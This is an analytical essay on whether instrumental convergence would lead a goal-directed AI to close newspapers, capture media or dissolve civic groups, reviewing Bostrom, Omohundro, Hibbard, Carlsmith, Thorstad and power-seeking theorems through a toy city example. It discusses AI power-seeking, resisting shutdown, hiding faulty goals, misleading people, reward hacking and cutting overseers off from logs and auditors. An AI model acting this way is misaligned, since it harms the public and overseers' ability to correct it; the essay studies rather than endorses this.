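# Would a goal-directed AI remove rival sources of information? Instrumental convergence, resources and independent institutions

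## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. An agent here is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in the way it believes will best serve those goals. Its final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help with something else. For example, a person who wants to see the Alps and a person who wants to open a bakery both have a reason to save money, and a stranger could guess this without knowing which person had which goal. Writers on AI risk apply the same reasoning to machines. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and an AI whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more computers, so both would have a reason to acquire them.

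Most of the writing on this thesis deals with survival, resources and power in general. Little of it deals specifically with whether a goal-directed AI would also have a reason to remove the sources of information it does not control and the groups of people who can organise without it. The AI might well gain if a newspaper or a trade union disappeared, but it might also lose something it needed. The claim that AIs would seek resources does not settle whether it would be better off.

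### What the thesis covers

The usual wording of the instrumental convergence thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom writes that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. Information comes under thinking better, because agents will tend to want many kinds of it for the help it gives them.

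Nothing on that list involves taking information away from others. Bostrom comes closer in his conclusion, arguing that even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. Whether a newspaper is such a threat still needs an argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closer still. His long list of things a power-seeking AI might do includes manipulating public discourse and weakening human institutions, along with hacking and making backup copies.

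Whether the claim that AIs seek resources covers newspapers and associations depends largely on what counts as a resource. Bostrom means time, space, matter and free energy, which mature technology could turn to almost any purpose. In that sense, a newspaper offers only an office and some paper, and an AI could find better sources of matter elsewhere. Carlsmith's examples include money, computing power, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence. A trusted newspaper has social influence, and so does an association that can bring two hundred people to a meeting. The claim therefore covers both in this wider sense, though an AI that wants their influence might do better to use them than to eliminate them.

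Power is the ability to bring about whichever of a wide range of outcomes one wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says an agent has more power when it can choose among a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Money and computing power are the standard examples of sources of power, since they raise the odds of achieving nearly any goal.

An agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do many things, from "power-over", the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who grows rich by curing cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients who recover. Bales reads the convergence thesis as a claim about power-to, and the definitions that Carlsmith and Tarsney use suggest that he is right.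 If so, showing that an AI which gains power will take any from people requires a further argument.

Tarsney leaves that further argument to others but indicates where it would apply. He imagines a group ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping anyone proposed. Each of them has complete power over the pizza at the same time. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, each can be sure of a result only if the others cannot block it. An AI and the people around it could be in either situation, and would probably be in the first on some matters and the second on others.

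An agent might not do everything that would help it achieve its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), who is sceptical of the whole line of argument, divides Bostrom's statement into the claim that certain things would help with many goals and the claim that many agents would pursue them. He adds a much stronger claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires, that agents would pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, even if closing a newspaper would help an AI achieve one goal, the AI may have other goals that forbid it, and an AI that closed one inconvenient paper need not go after the rest.

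### A city with a newspaper and a residents' association

An AI might run a city's services and its official news channel with one final goal, which is to get residents to approve as many of its projects as possible. These could include a tram line, an incinerator or a car park on a former playing field. The AI would value an incinerator that poisons the next street as much as a clean one, provided that residents approved it.

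The AI does not control the city's local newspaper or its residents' association. The newspaper, which investigates the projects, is a *rival information source*, meaning a channel outside the AI's control through which people learn things that may lead them to act against the AI's goal. The association, which can organise a refusal, is an *independent social structure*, meaning a group or institution whose members can inform each other and act together without going through the AI.

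This case is favourable to the view that AIs would remove rival sources of information, because residents' opinions are part of what this AI wants. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi would have no interest in the local paper unless the paper's readers might, for example, vote to cut off the AI's electricity. So even a conclusive result about the city would not show that *almost any* goal gives a reason to remove rival sources, since that claim has to hold for the pi calculator too.

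### One newspaper, two roles

A newspaper can inform both an AI and people who may oppose it. Suppose a reporter discovers that the planned tram line runs over an old mine shaft that the AI did not know about. The AI reads the article, moves the line, and wins an approval that it would otherwise have lost. But the people who live above the shaft read the article too, and by evening the association has four hundred signatures against the tram.

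Economists have studied this problem in dictatorships. The abstract of *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* describes a ruler who has no competitive elections to keep his officials honest, so he must learn about them some other way. He can use a secret service, but it may collude with the officials. He can instead allow free media, which keep officials in check by pooling what people know, but may also help citizens act together against him.

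There are real cities where both roles showed up within about a year of each other. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform much like Twitter, and they begin with protests against factories for paraxylene, an industrial chemical. In Maoming in March 2014, hundreds of people gathered one morning against a planned plant. Someone put pictures on Weibo at 8:38, and tens of thousands joined the protests. In Chengdu the year before, residents had used Weibo to call a demonstration for a Saturday in May. The city government read the posts as well. It turned that weekend into working days and required students to be in school, and only a few hundred people came, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. (Two cities can differ in many ways, so the comparison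 is suggestive and no more.)

The wider data fit the anecdotes. Qin and colleagues could use Weibo posts to predict most of the protests and strikes they studied one day ahead, and to predict which politicians would face corruption charges up to a year before the first legal step. The government was therefore getting useful information from the platform. In a later paper, *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Qin, Strömberg and Wu followed events up to 2017. They found that social media still informed the government's opponents too, with a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes from place to place despite strict censorship.

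The AI in the city would presumably want to keep receiving the reporter's findings while stopping them from reaching the residents. That would be simple enough if the AI and the residents had separate sources. Doing it when both rely on one newspaper is awkward, and perhaps self-defeating, because a local paper learns much of what it knows from readers who call in, and it may lose those tips if it loses its readers.

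Tarsney argues that free information never narrows an agent's options, since the agent can always act as though it had learned nothing. Taken by itself, this argument gives an AI a reason to keep a newspaper as a source for its own use. The strength of that reason depends on what the AI already knows. Bostrom observes that information has no instrumental value to an agent if it would never change the agent's decisions, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. For example, an AI with sensors on every pipe and tram might learn almost nothing from a reporter.

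### Remove, capture, ignore, preserve

An AI could respond to a rival source or an independent group in at least four ways.

| Response | The newspaper | The residents' association |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | It closes, or residents can no longer get it | It dissolves, or its members can no longer reach each other |
| Capture | It still appears, and the AI controls what it prints | It still meets, and the AI controls what it decides |
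| Ignore | The AI neither hinders it nor helps it | The AI neither hinders it nor helps it |
| Preserve | The AI bears some cost to keep it in print and independent | The AI bears some cost to keep it active and independent |

*Inequality and Media Capture* (Petrova, 2007) models a society in which the rich can pay to influence what a media outlet publishes. The dictator modelled in *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) can censor the independent media or co-opt the well-informed elite who would otherwise use those media to warn the public. He can also invest in propaganda and police. Capture would appeal to the AI in the city because the newspaper would keep its good reputation, which would now benefit the AI. But a captured newspaper would no longer tell the AI about mine shafts either, unless its reporters kept investigating and reported to the AI in private.

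Propaganda can fall under either ignoring or removal in the table. If the AI argues back through its official channel and residents can still find and read the newspaper, it has left the newspaper alone, which counts as ignoring it. Chinese officials did this during the paraxylene disputes, when government accounts repeatedly posted that the chemical was no more carcinogenic than coffee. If the AI instead floods every screen in the city until nobody can find the newspaper's stories, it has cut people off from the source, which counts as removal even though the presses are still running.

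An AI that ignores a newspaper and one that wants to preserve it look the same from outside until the newspaper runs out of money, when only the second finds it a subsidy. Their motives also differ. An AI might ignore people because they no longer matter to it. Bales suggests that a sufficiently capable system would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human opposition, and so little incentive to seek power over anyone. Preserving a source implies that the AI gets something from it. This difference in motives makes toleration hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues argue that the Chinese government has the tools to clear sensitive posts from Weibo and so must see a benefit in leaving them up. That is plausible, and their results on prediction show what the benefit could be. But they also say that monitoring millions of users would be very costly, and a government that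 tolerates posts because of the expense is closer to ignoring them than to preserving them.

### One user, one overseer, a whole society

The same four responses are possible at very different scales. The smallest case is a single user who asks a chatbot about a lump or a marriage but can also ask a doctor or a sister. A few discouraging sentences might be enough to cut that person off from the sister. A larger case is the organisation that oversees the AI, where the rival sources are logs, auditors and employees who compare notes. Any of these might lead the organisation to correct the system or switch it off. The largest case is a whole society, with its press, courts, unions and clubs.

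The city contains all three sizes: a resident who asks the AI's helpline whether this morning's story is true, a council office that reviews the AI's work, and the public, with its newspaper and its association.

Evidence from one scale is a poor guide to another. An AI might turn one person away from rival sources of information with a few sentences, but doing the same across a society would require control over networks, printers and probably the police, and many people would notice. The number of alternative sources also differs. A country that loses one newspaper usually has others, while a lonely user may have only two people to ask, and an overseeing organisation may depend on a single monitoring system.

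Nobody has yet observed an AI governing a society with a free press, so all the evidence on the question is indirect. Verbal arguments and theorems about power concern idealised agents, which real systems may not resemble. Economic models give exact answers, but those answers depend on the models' assumptions. Human rulers have both closed and tolerated newspapers, but they need soldiers and taxpayers in ways that an AI might not. Experimenters can test AI models in invented situations, but the models may behave differently in real ones. Deployed systems do act in real situations, but outsiders can rarely tell what goal, if any, lay behind their behaviour.

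## The argument from resource acquisition to removing rival sources

The argument that AIs would gather resources goes back to a short conference paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). It argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because certain "drives" would appear in almost any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took care to prevent them. The transcript of Omohundro's presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot whose goal takes no account of the people it might hurt. If someone unplugs the robot, it can't win any more games, so it has a reason to stop them. It could also play more or better chess with more space, time, free energy and matter, so it has a reason to take those too.

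Bostrom took the argument further, noting that an AI with self-copying space probes would need very few resources to acquire each additional star system, so it might keep expanding even if the extra matter was of little use to it. An AI whose goals concerned only one small region of space could still use distant matter to build computers and defences for that region. Even an AI with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could go on using resources to recount them.

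Omohundro's list consists of self-improvement, rationality, preserving one's goals, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Like Bostrom's list, it does not include depriving other people of information.

Omohundro's talk discusses other agents as a danger to the AI's own mind. He imagines an AI that loves books but wants to burn them after taking a suggestion from a malicious arsonist. An AI that wants to keep its goals therefore has a reason to be careful about the messages it receives. It has a reason to care about messages that reach people only if those people can change its goals, switch it off or otherwise get in its way. So self-protection and goal preservation seem much closer than resource acquisition to a reason for closing a newspaper, since a newspaper can persuade a council to switch the AI off.

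### Hibbard on options and information

Chapter 5 of Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives most of the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom leave out. It starts from Omohundro's list and adds that an agent can do better by keeping its own future options open and reducing those of its competitors.

Hibbard's evidence is a program he wrote in 1980 to play Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The program scored each position by adding up several features that might matter to a human player, and it learned how much weight to give each one. A useless feature would end up with a weight of zero. Hibbard then added a new feature, the number of moves available to the program minus the number available to its opponent. The program improved greatly, and nobody in his university department could beat it any more. Its human opponents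 often had only one or two legal moves and had to make bad ones.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hibbard draws. In Othello one player's win is the other's loss, so anything that hampers the opponent helps, but most dealings between an AI and the people around it are not like that. The new feature also combined the program's moves and its opponent's moves into a single number, so the program could not weight them separately. It may have improved largely because it kept its own options open. Finally, both players in Othello see the whole board, so the program had no chance to hide anything or to learn anything by leaving its opponent free.

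Hibbard's argument about information does not depend on the game. He imagines a corporation called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion for news, shopping, phone calls and conversation. One central AI runs all the companions, works out who influences whom, and is instructed to maximise profits. This AI could fail to mention choices that would reduce profits. It could also get a user's friends to put pressure on the user, or spread destructive gossip to punish such choices.

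More generally, Hibbard argues, an agent whose goals conflict with other agents' goals will deny them information, because people who know less are worse at getting what they want. It will keep secrets, mislead people, hide the fact that it is misleading them, and watch for signs that they have found out. It can also make things harder to understand, as when an expert firm complicates financial structures to gain an advantage over its customers. It will try to learn everyone else's secrets, since better observations give it better predictions. Hibbard thinks governments already behave this way for the same reason.

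These are mostly ways for an AI to control what it tells people. Shutting down a rival source, such as a newspaper, would take more resources and be much harder to hide. Hibbard does not argue in the chapter that an AI would do this, though it follows fairly naturally from what he says about conflict.

He also allows that cooperating with other agents may sometimes serve an agent best, and notes that game theorists have studied this in detail. This qualification is brief but important. For example, a residents' association that could stop a tram might also be the only body that could get two hundred people to accept it.

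Hibbard prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions" to "drives". The kind of agent he describes has no motives apart from its utility function, the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes, so it will spy, lie and manipulate only if doing so raises its expected score. If people prefer a future without those things, some utility function expresses that preference. Finding that function and getting an AI to adopt it is the hard part, which Hibbard addresses in later chapters.

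### What the argument has to assume

To get from Hibbard's general claim to a closed newspaper or a dissolved association, one has to assume five things:

1. The AI's success depends on what people outside its control do.
2. What those people do depends on what they learn and on whether they can organise.
3. On balance, rival information sources and independent groups lead people to act against the AI's goal.
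4. Removing the source or group serves the goal better than capturing it, arguing against it or ignoring it, once the AI has counted the costs.
5. Nothing else the AI values outweighs the gain.

The argument for acquiring resources does not need premises 1 to 3, because matter and energy are useful to an AI that calculates pi regardless of what people around it read. The argument does need something like premise 4, since an AI might do better to buy electricity than to steal it, and it also needs premise 5. The argument for removing rival sources therefore shares the difficulties with premises 4 and 5, and also faces those with premises 1 to 3.

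Premise 1, that success depends on other people, is fairly easy to defend for present-day systems. People can switch them off, retrain them or stop paying for their electricity, which would hinder almost any goal. But the premise stops being true once an AI no longer needs anyone's permission, and Bales's suggestion that a very capable system would have little to fear from human opposition amounts to denying it. A very weak AI may depend on people completely but have no means of removing rival sources. So the argument probably fits an AI of intermediate capability better than a very weak or very capable one.

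Premise 2 is hard to dispute in general, given how the protest in Maoming grew after someone posted pictures of it. It has two parts, and one can hold without the other. Residents may all know that an incinerator is dangerous and still do nothing because each expects the others to stay at home, so an association matters even if it tells its members nothing new.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the source reports. A newspaper that tells residents the tram is safe helps the AI win approvals, and residents will believe the newspaper more readily than the AI's own channel. For the premise to hold, the AI would have to expect bad news from the newspaper to hurt its goal more than good news helps, over the whole time the newspaper might stay open.

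Premise 4 looks the most fragile, and some invented numbers show why.

Suppose the AI in the city proposes ten projects a year, and residents approve six of them while the newspaper is independent. If the AI closed the newspaper, residents would no longer read its criticism and would approve eight. But the AI would also miss the next mine shaft and lose one approval, and residents angry about the closure would reject two more projects. That leaves five, so the AI has no reason to close the newspaper, even though premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are all true. If it could secretly take the newspaper over, it would avoid the anger and lose only the approval that depended on the reporters' findings, which leaves seven.

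The AI may lose less information by dissolving an association than by closing a newspaper. But dissolving the association may also achieve less, because its members can go on meeting in private homes.

### The case from MIRI and Carlsmith

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that an AI far beyond that level is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. Its evidence that progress will continue past the human level includes the board game Go, where computers went in a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present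 methods.

Carlsmith's argument has smaller steps, which Thorstad restates as six claims about the years up to 2070. The first two are that powerful AI agents will become feasible and affordable, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than agents with faulty goals that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some of the faulty agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument needs only a few agents to seek power, so it does not require almost every goal to lead to this behaviour.

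Both arguments strengthen premise 3. If an AI has a goal that people would reject once they understood it, accurate reporting about the AI will tend to turn people against it, whatever the goal is. If an AI plans to cover a continent with computers to calculate pi, a reporter who finds the plans threatens them as much as a reporter would threaten the plans of the AI in the city. This is probably the best reason to think that the argument extends beyond AIs that care about public opinion. Even Thorstad, who rejects the wider case, agrees that a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to help itself by telling them so.

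MIRI's claim about capability has a less clear effect. A superintelligent AI could close a newspaper more easily than a less capable one could. It could also write better replies to the newspaper, buy it without anyone noticing, or reach a position where the newspaper's readers could do nothing to stop it. Greater ability makes all of these options easier, so it does not show that removal would be the best choice.

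Carlsmith has since distinguished between power-seeking that is "easy" and power-seeking that is not, as Taylor (2026) summarises in *Misguided power-seeking*. Power-seeking is easy when the AI has a plan that is highly likely to succeed if it tries. An AI in that position could leave newspapers alone. Newspapers matter most when power-seeking is not easy, because people who have been warned and can organise might then determine whether the AI succeeds.

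In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) also criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He argues that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, an AI with alien motives might leave newspapers alone because people had told it to, and premise 5 would fail.

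### Three claims about power, applied to a newspaper

Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent, what it will pursue and whether it will go to catastrophic lengths. Premises 1 to 4 concern the first of these, and together they imply that closing a newspaper would help the AI. To conclude that the AI will try, the argument needs premise 5, which concerns the second.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim about catastrophe, in particular the argument from misalignment. This argument holds that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, which would pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that the term "misaligned" is too broad, since it would include a harmless AI that valued green-tea drinking slightly more than it should. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, which he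 calls "catastrophic underweighting", or care so much about something else that achievable gains would outweigh the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

Thorstad reviews defenders' explanations of how an AI could end up like that. Designers may reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. An AI may also learn a goal that fits its training environment but not others. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Faulty goals may also be hard to detect, partly because an AI that has them may have a reason to hide them.

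Thorstad accepts all this up to a point but doubts that it scales to catastrophe. He argues that many of the examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand a good deal about morality and their broad training should leave less room for crude mistakes. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

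That exchange counts against the old idea that an AI would take instructions literally because it couldn't understand what people meant, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act. A model may answer a question about tumours correctly and then behave differently when it has tools and a task. A model with harmful goals would also have every reason to give the same answer. And a model could understand a moral rule without caring about it, as many criminals do.

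The tomato example is more relevant to newspapers than to Thorstad's own question. The agent could reduce the number of dry tomatoes it saw by watering them or by not looking. The AI in the city is in a similar position, except that the residents do the looking. If it is rewarded when residents notice fewer flaws, it could fix the flaws or close the newspaper that reports them. It could close the newspaper without having monstrous values, if it cared somewhat too little about a free press, as many human officials have. So one could accept everything Thorstad says about catastrophe and still expect some AIs to close newspapers.

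Taylor suggests that an AI might instead seek power without a good reason. He argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power that does not come from any calculation about their goals. A model might also be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a hack serves a sensible plan, and so carry out a dangerous step in a plan that could never work. Such a model might take a newspaper offline even if premises 1 to 4 were all false. The attack would still do harm, but it would not support instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about what agents have reason to do.

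### Whether the thesis predicts anything

A more basic complaint is that instrumental convergence is too vague to test. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a LessWrong forum post, Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise, argues that the concept has always been poorly defined and that this may be impossible to fix. On the best reading Arepo can find, the concept's predictions are much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should produce. Arepo adds that sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence have a poor record, but that people who worry about AI takeover give this one a lot of weight.

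The complaint has some force for newspapers, which are resources only in the wider sense of the word. If defenders of the thesis could choose the meaning of "resource" after seeing the outcome, they could explain a closed newspaper as the elimination of a threat and an open one as the preservation of a resource, so the thesis would not predict whether an AI would close newspapers.

Defenders can answer the charge of incoherence quite easily. The article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. People who found it could tell that someone had built it to achieve something, without knowing what, because many different goals would have led the aliens to use such cables. Other defenders have tried to make the idea precise with theorems about power, which Thorstad also criticises, and the philosopher Gallow has used decision theory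 to test whether the idea supports Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe.

But showing that the idea of convergence is coherent does not show which strategies converge. Bostrom himself warned that the thesis can be used to predict an agent's instrumental values but not its specific actions, and closing a newspaper is a specific action. The five premises at least make the claim about newspapers testable, because an AI that met all five and still left a hostile newspaper alone would count against it. The poor record of armchair predictions is a good reason for lower confidence, but it does not identify a false premise.

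### Agents without a single overriding goal

The argument so far assumes an agent that chooses actions by how well they serve its goals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that no intelligent system could work the way convergence requires. Living things, he argues, do not rank every outcome on a single scale. Evolution gave them many separate preferences, such as hunger, fear and concern for others, which different situations trigger and which keep each other in check. Large language models, in his view, pick up a similar mixture from human writing. He argues that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

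Heylighen includes "elimination of obstacles" among the supposedly convergent goals, and this applies more directly to rival newspapers than anything on Omohundro's or Bostrom's lists. He argues that no agent could achieve it. An AI protecting its paperclip factory from every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and every living person. It would then have to work out how the remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but exposes the factory to rust. The number of combinations grows so fast that a computer made from every particle in the universe could not check them all.

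This is a good argument against an AI that plans for every possible obstacle, but an AI would need to notice only one obstacle to close a newspaper. Mayors have silenced newspapers without first listing everything else that could go wrong. Heylighen's own account explains how, since rough preferences direct attention to whatever seems relevant, and a front-page story about the incinerator would seem very relevant.

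His point about human writing is also weaker here than it is for the paperclip factory, because many people have recommended closing newspapers, while almost nobody has recommended turning people into paperclips. Most of a model's training text may well condemn censorship, but the text also includes arguments for it, often about public order, that a model could reproduce fluently.

Defenders also dispute the claim that intelligent agents will keep inconsistent preferences. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. An agent that notices this has a reason to fix its preferences. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, adds that similar incentives apply to the processes that produce agents, whether people design the agents deliberately or select them for success.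 Bostrom was more cautious, noting that an agent may lose little from some inconsistency if nobody is around to exploit it.

Even if Grace is right, an agent could rank all outcomes consistently and still value honesty, the law and a free press alongside its tram line. Pressure towards consistency would make it weigh these values against each other in a stable way, but would not make it drop any of them. Heylighen's case for many values therefore still challenges premise 5, though it does not show that the agent will value newspapers.

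His last argument bears on premise 4. An AI cannot learn much about the world by thinking harder about data it already has, he writes, and the best way to gather new data is for large numbers of people to work with AI and with instruments such as satellites and microscopes. An AI that cut people off from each other would then damage its own supply of knowledge. A defender could reply that the AI might gather data with its own sensors and robots, or that it could close newspapers but let scientists keep working. But scientists who have just seen a newspaper closed may become more careful about what they report.

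## What the theorems about power show

The verbal arguments don't establish how many goals would give an AI a reason to close a newspaper or dissolve an association. Since 2016, several researchers have tried to replace "almost any goal" with something they could count or prove. They describe an imaginary world exactly, assume an agent that always chooses the best action for its goal, and work out what agents with different goals would do. None of the main theorems is about newspapers or associations, but small versions of the same calculations can include them.

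### Taking resources from a region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and decides how much of its resources to use there. Some actions consume resources, and some produce new ones. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the plan with the highest total score.

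Extra resources never hurt this agent, because it can leave them unused. Suppose it does not care what happens in some region, and exploiting the region would return more resources than it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", and give building solar panels as an example. They prove that the agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch, as long as the rest of its plan does not need the same resources in the meantime. They also prove that if the resources gained would allow a better plan elsewhere than the agent could carry out without them, every optimal plan exploits the region. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

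They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many ones as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. It can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip a bit. If people live in a region with zero weight, and the other regions contain enough zeros, the agent burns all of the people's bits or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent turns its bits into ones or burns them, and leaves at most one zero. In both cases, residents who liked their bits the way they were don't get to keep them that way.

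In this model, a newspaper can supply materials to the agent but cannot threaten it. Each region changes only through its own state and the agent's actions there, and regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. People in one region therefore cannot read about the agent's plans for another or vote to stop them. The agent could still have a reason to keep a newspaper, because the model's definition of resources is broad enough to cover technology. One could count a reporter's findings as a resource that the newspaper's region produces at each step, and the agent would leave the newspaper running if those findings were worth more than the scrap value of the building. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that the agent will trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

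They doubt that this would protect anyone, because a powerful agent would want the roughly ten million joules of sunlight that each square metre of land receives a day. This argument is good for farmland but much weaker for a newspaper office.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the theorems but finds them unsurprising. He compares the agent's behavior to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds to powder every morning. He adds that the designers choose how much weight the agent gives the human region, and that an agent with a high weight will move resources there from elsewhere. This is a fair reply to the claim about resources, but a high weight does not protect the region from interference, because the agent also rearranges regions it cares about. An AI that cared a great deal about how well informed a city was might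 close a newspaper it considered inaccurate.

### Counting goals

Other theorems count how many goals favour each choice. Suppose an AI has to decide whether a playing field becomes a tram depot, an incinerator or a car park. Nobody knows what the AI wants, so suppose the six possible rankings of these outcomes are equally likely. The AI must first choose between keeping both the depot and the incinerator possible and allowing only the car park. It will keep the depot and the incinerator possible if either is its favourite outcome, which is true in four of the six rankings. So two thirds of the possible goals favour keeping two outcomes open, although none of them involves valuing open options for their own sake.

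Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of this. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and it multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. They define the POWER of a state as how well an agent could do from there onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions:

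POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step, so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while a state from which the agent can move to either of two dead ends has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

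An average like this depends on which reward functions one considers likely, so Turner and colleagues also wanted a result that holds regardless of that judgement. If any reward function makes the smaller branch better, swapping the rewards of that branch's states with those of matching states in the larger branch gives a reward function that makes the larger branch better. On the playing field, swapping the car park with the depot pairs the two rankings that put the car park first with the two that put the depot first. The remaining two rankings put the incinerator first, which also favours the larger branch. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, in which the larger branch always gets at least as many votes as the smaller one.

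Their best-known conclusion concerns shutdown, which in such a model is usually a state the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its average reward over the long run and can settle into several other states, most rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who hits a ghost stays on the "game over" screen permanently, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run situations.

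If the local newspaper might persuade the council to switch off the city's AI, the AI would have a reason to prevent that under most goals, but closing the newspaper is only one possible way to do it. The same theorems also suggest a reason to leave the newspaper alone. Turner and colleagues note that an optimal robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. Similarly, an AI that leaves a trusted newspaper open this year can still close it next year, but an AI that closes it may never win back the readers' trust. The comparison fails if the newspaper, unlike a vase, could use the extra year to get the AI switched off.

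Only one agent makes choices in this model. Other people can appear only as part of the rules that take one state to another, so they have no options of their own for the agent to take away. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

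Later work relaxed some of the assumptions, as Clark recounts in *The Veto Variable* (2026). In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a wide class of decision-makers whose objectives can be swapped for others. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results come from analysis, not from observing trained systems. Turner has also warned that trained systems do not optimise reward.

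### A residents' association with a veto

Suppose the residents' association can veto the car park on the playing field but nothing else, and the AI can dissolve the association before deciding what to build. The AI can build the depot or the incinerator if the association stays, and can also build the car park if it dissolves the association.

Suppose first that dissolving the association takes no effort or resources. The AI then does no worse by dissolving it, whatever its goal, because it can still build the depot or the incinerator if it prefers one of those. It gains only if it prefers the car park to both, which is the case for a third of goals. For the other two thirds, the association makes no difference. Tarsney assumes that an agent chooses at random between equally good options, so half of these indifferent AIs would also dissolve the association. In total, two thirds of AIs would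 dissolve it, although only one third would have any reason to.

If removal carries any penalty, however small, the AI does better without it under the two thirds of goals for which removal otherwise makes no difference. As the penalty grows, the same becomes true for some of the remaining third. If the AI assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, then removal with a penalty of c is worthwhile for a share (1 − c)³/3 of goals. This share is about 24% when the penalty is 0.1 and about 4% when it is 0.5.

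Dissolving the association still counts as seeking power by Turner and colleagues' definition, because it raises the AI's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, the average best of three draws. The dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses an environment with the same numbers to prove that the action leading to more POWER isn't always optimal for more goals. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal for a third of goals, while the other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for two thirds. The dissertation describes seeking power in such cases as a detour. So proving that closing a newspaper would make an AI more powerful would not show that closing it is optimal for most goals.

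The result also depends on how much the association can block. If it could veto two of the three outcomes, removing it would serve two thirds of goals, and if it could switch the AI off, removing it might serve nearly all of them. Removing an allotment society that can block nothing would serve none of them.

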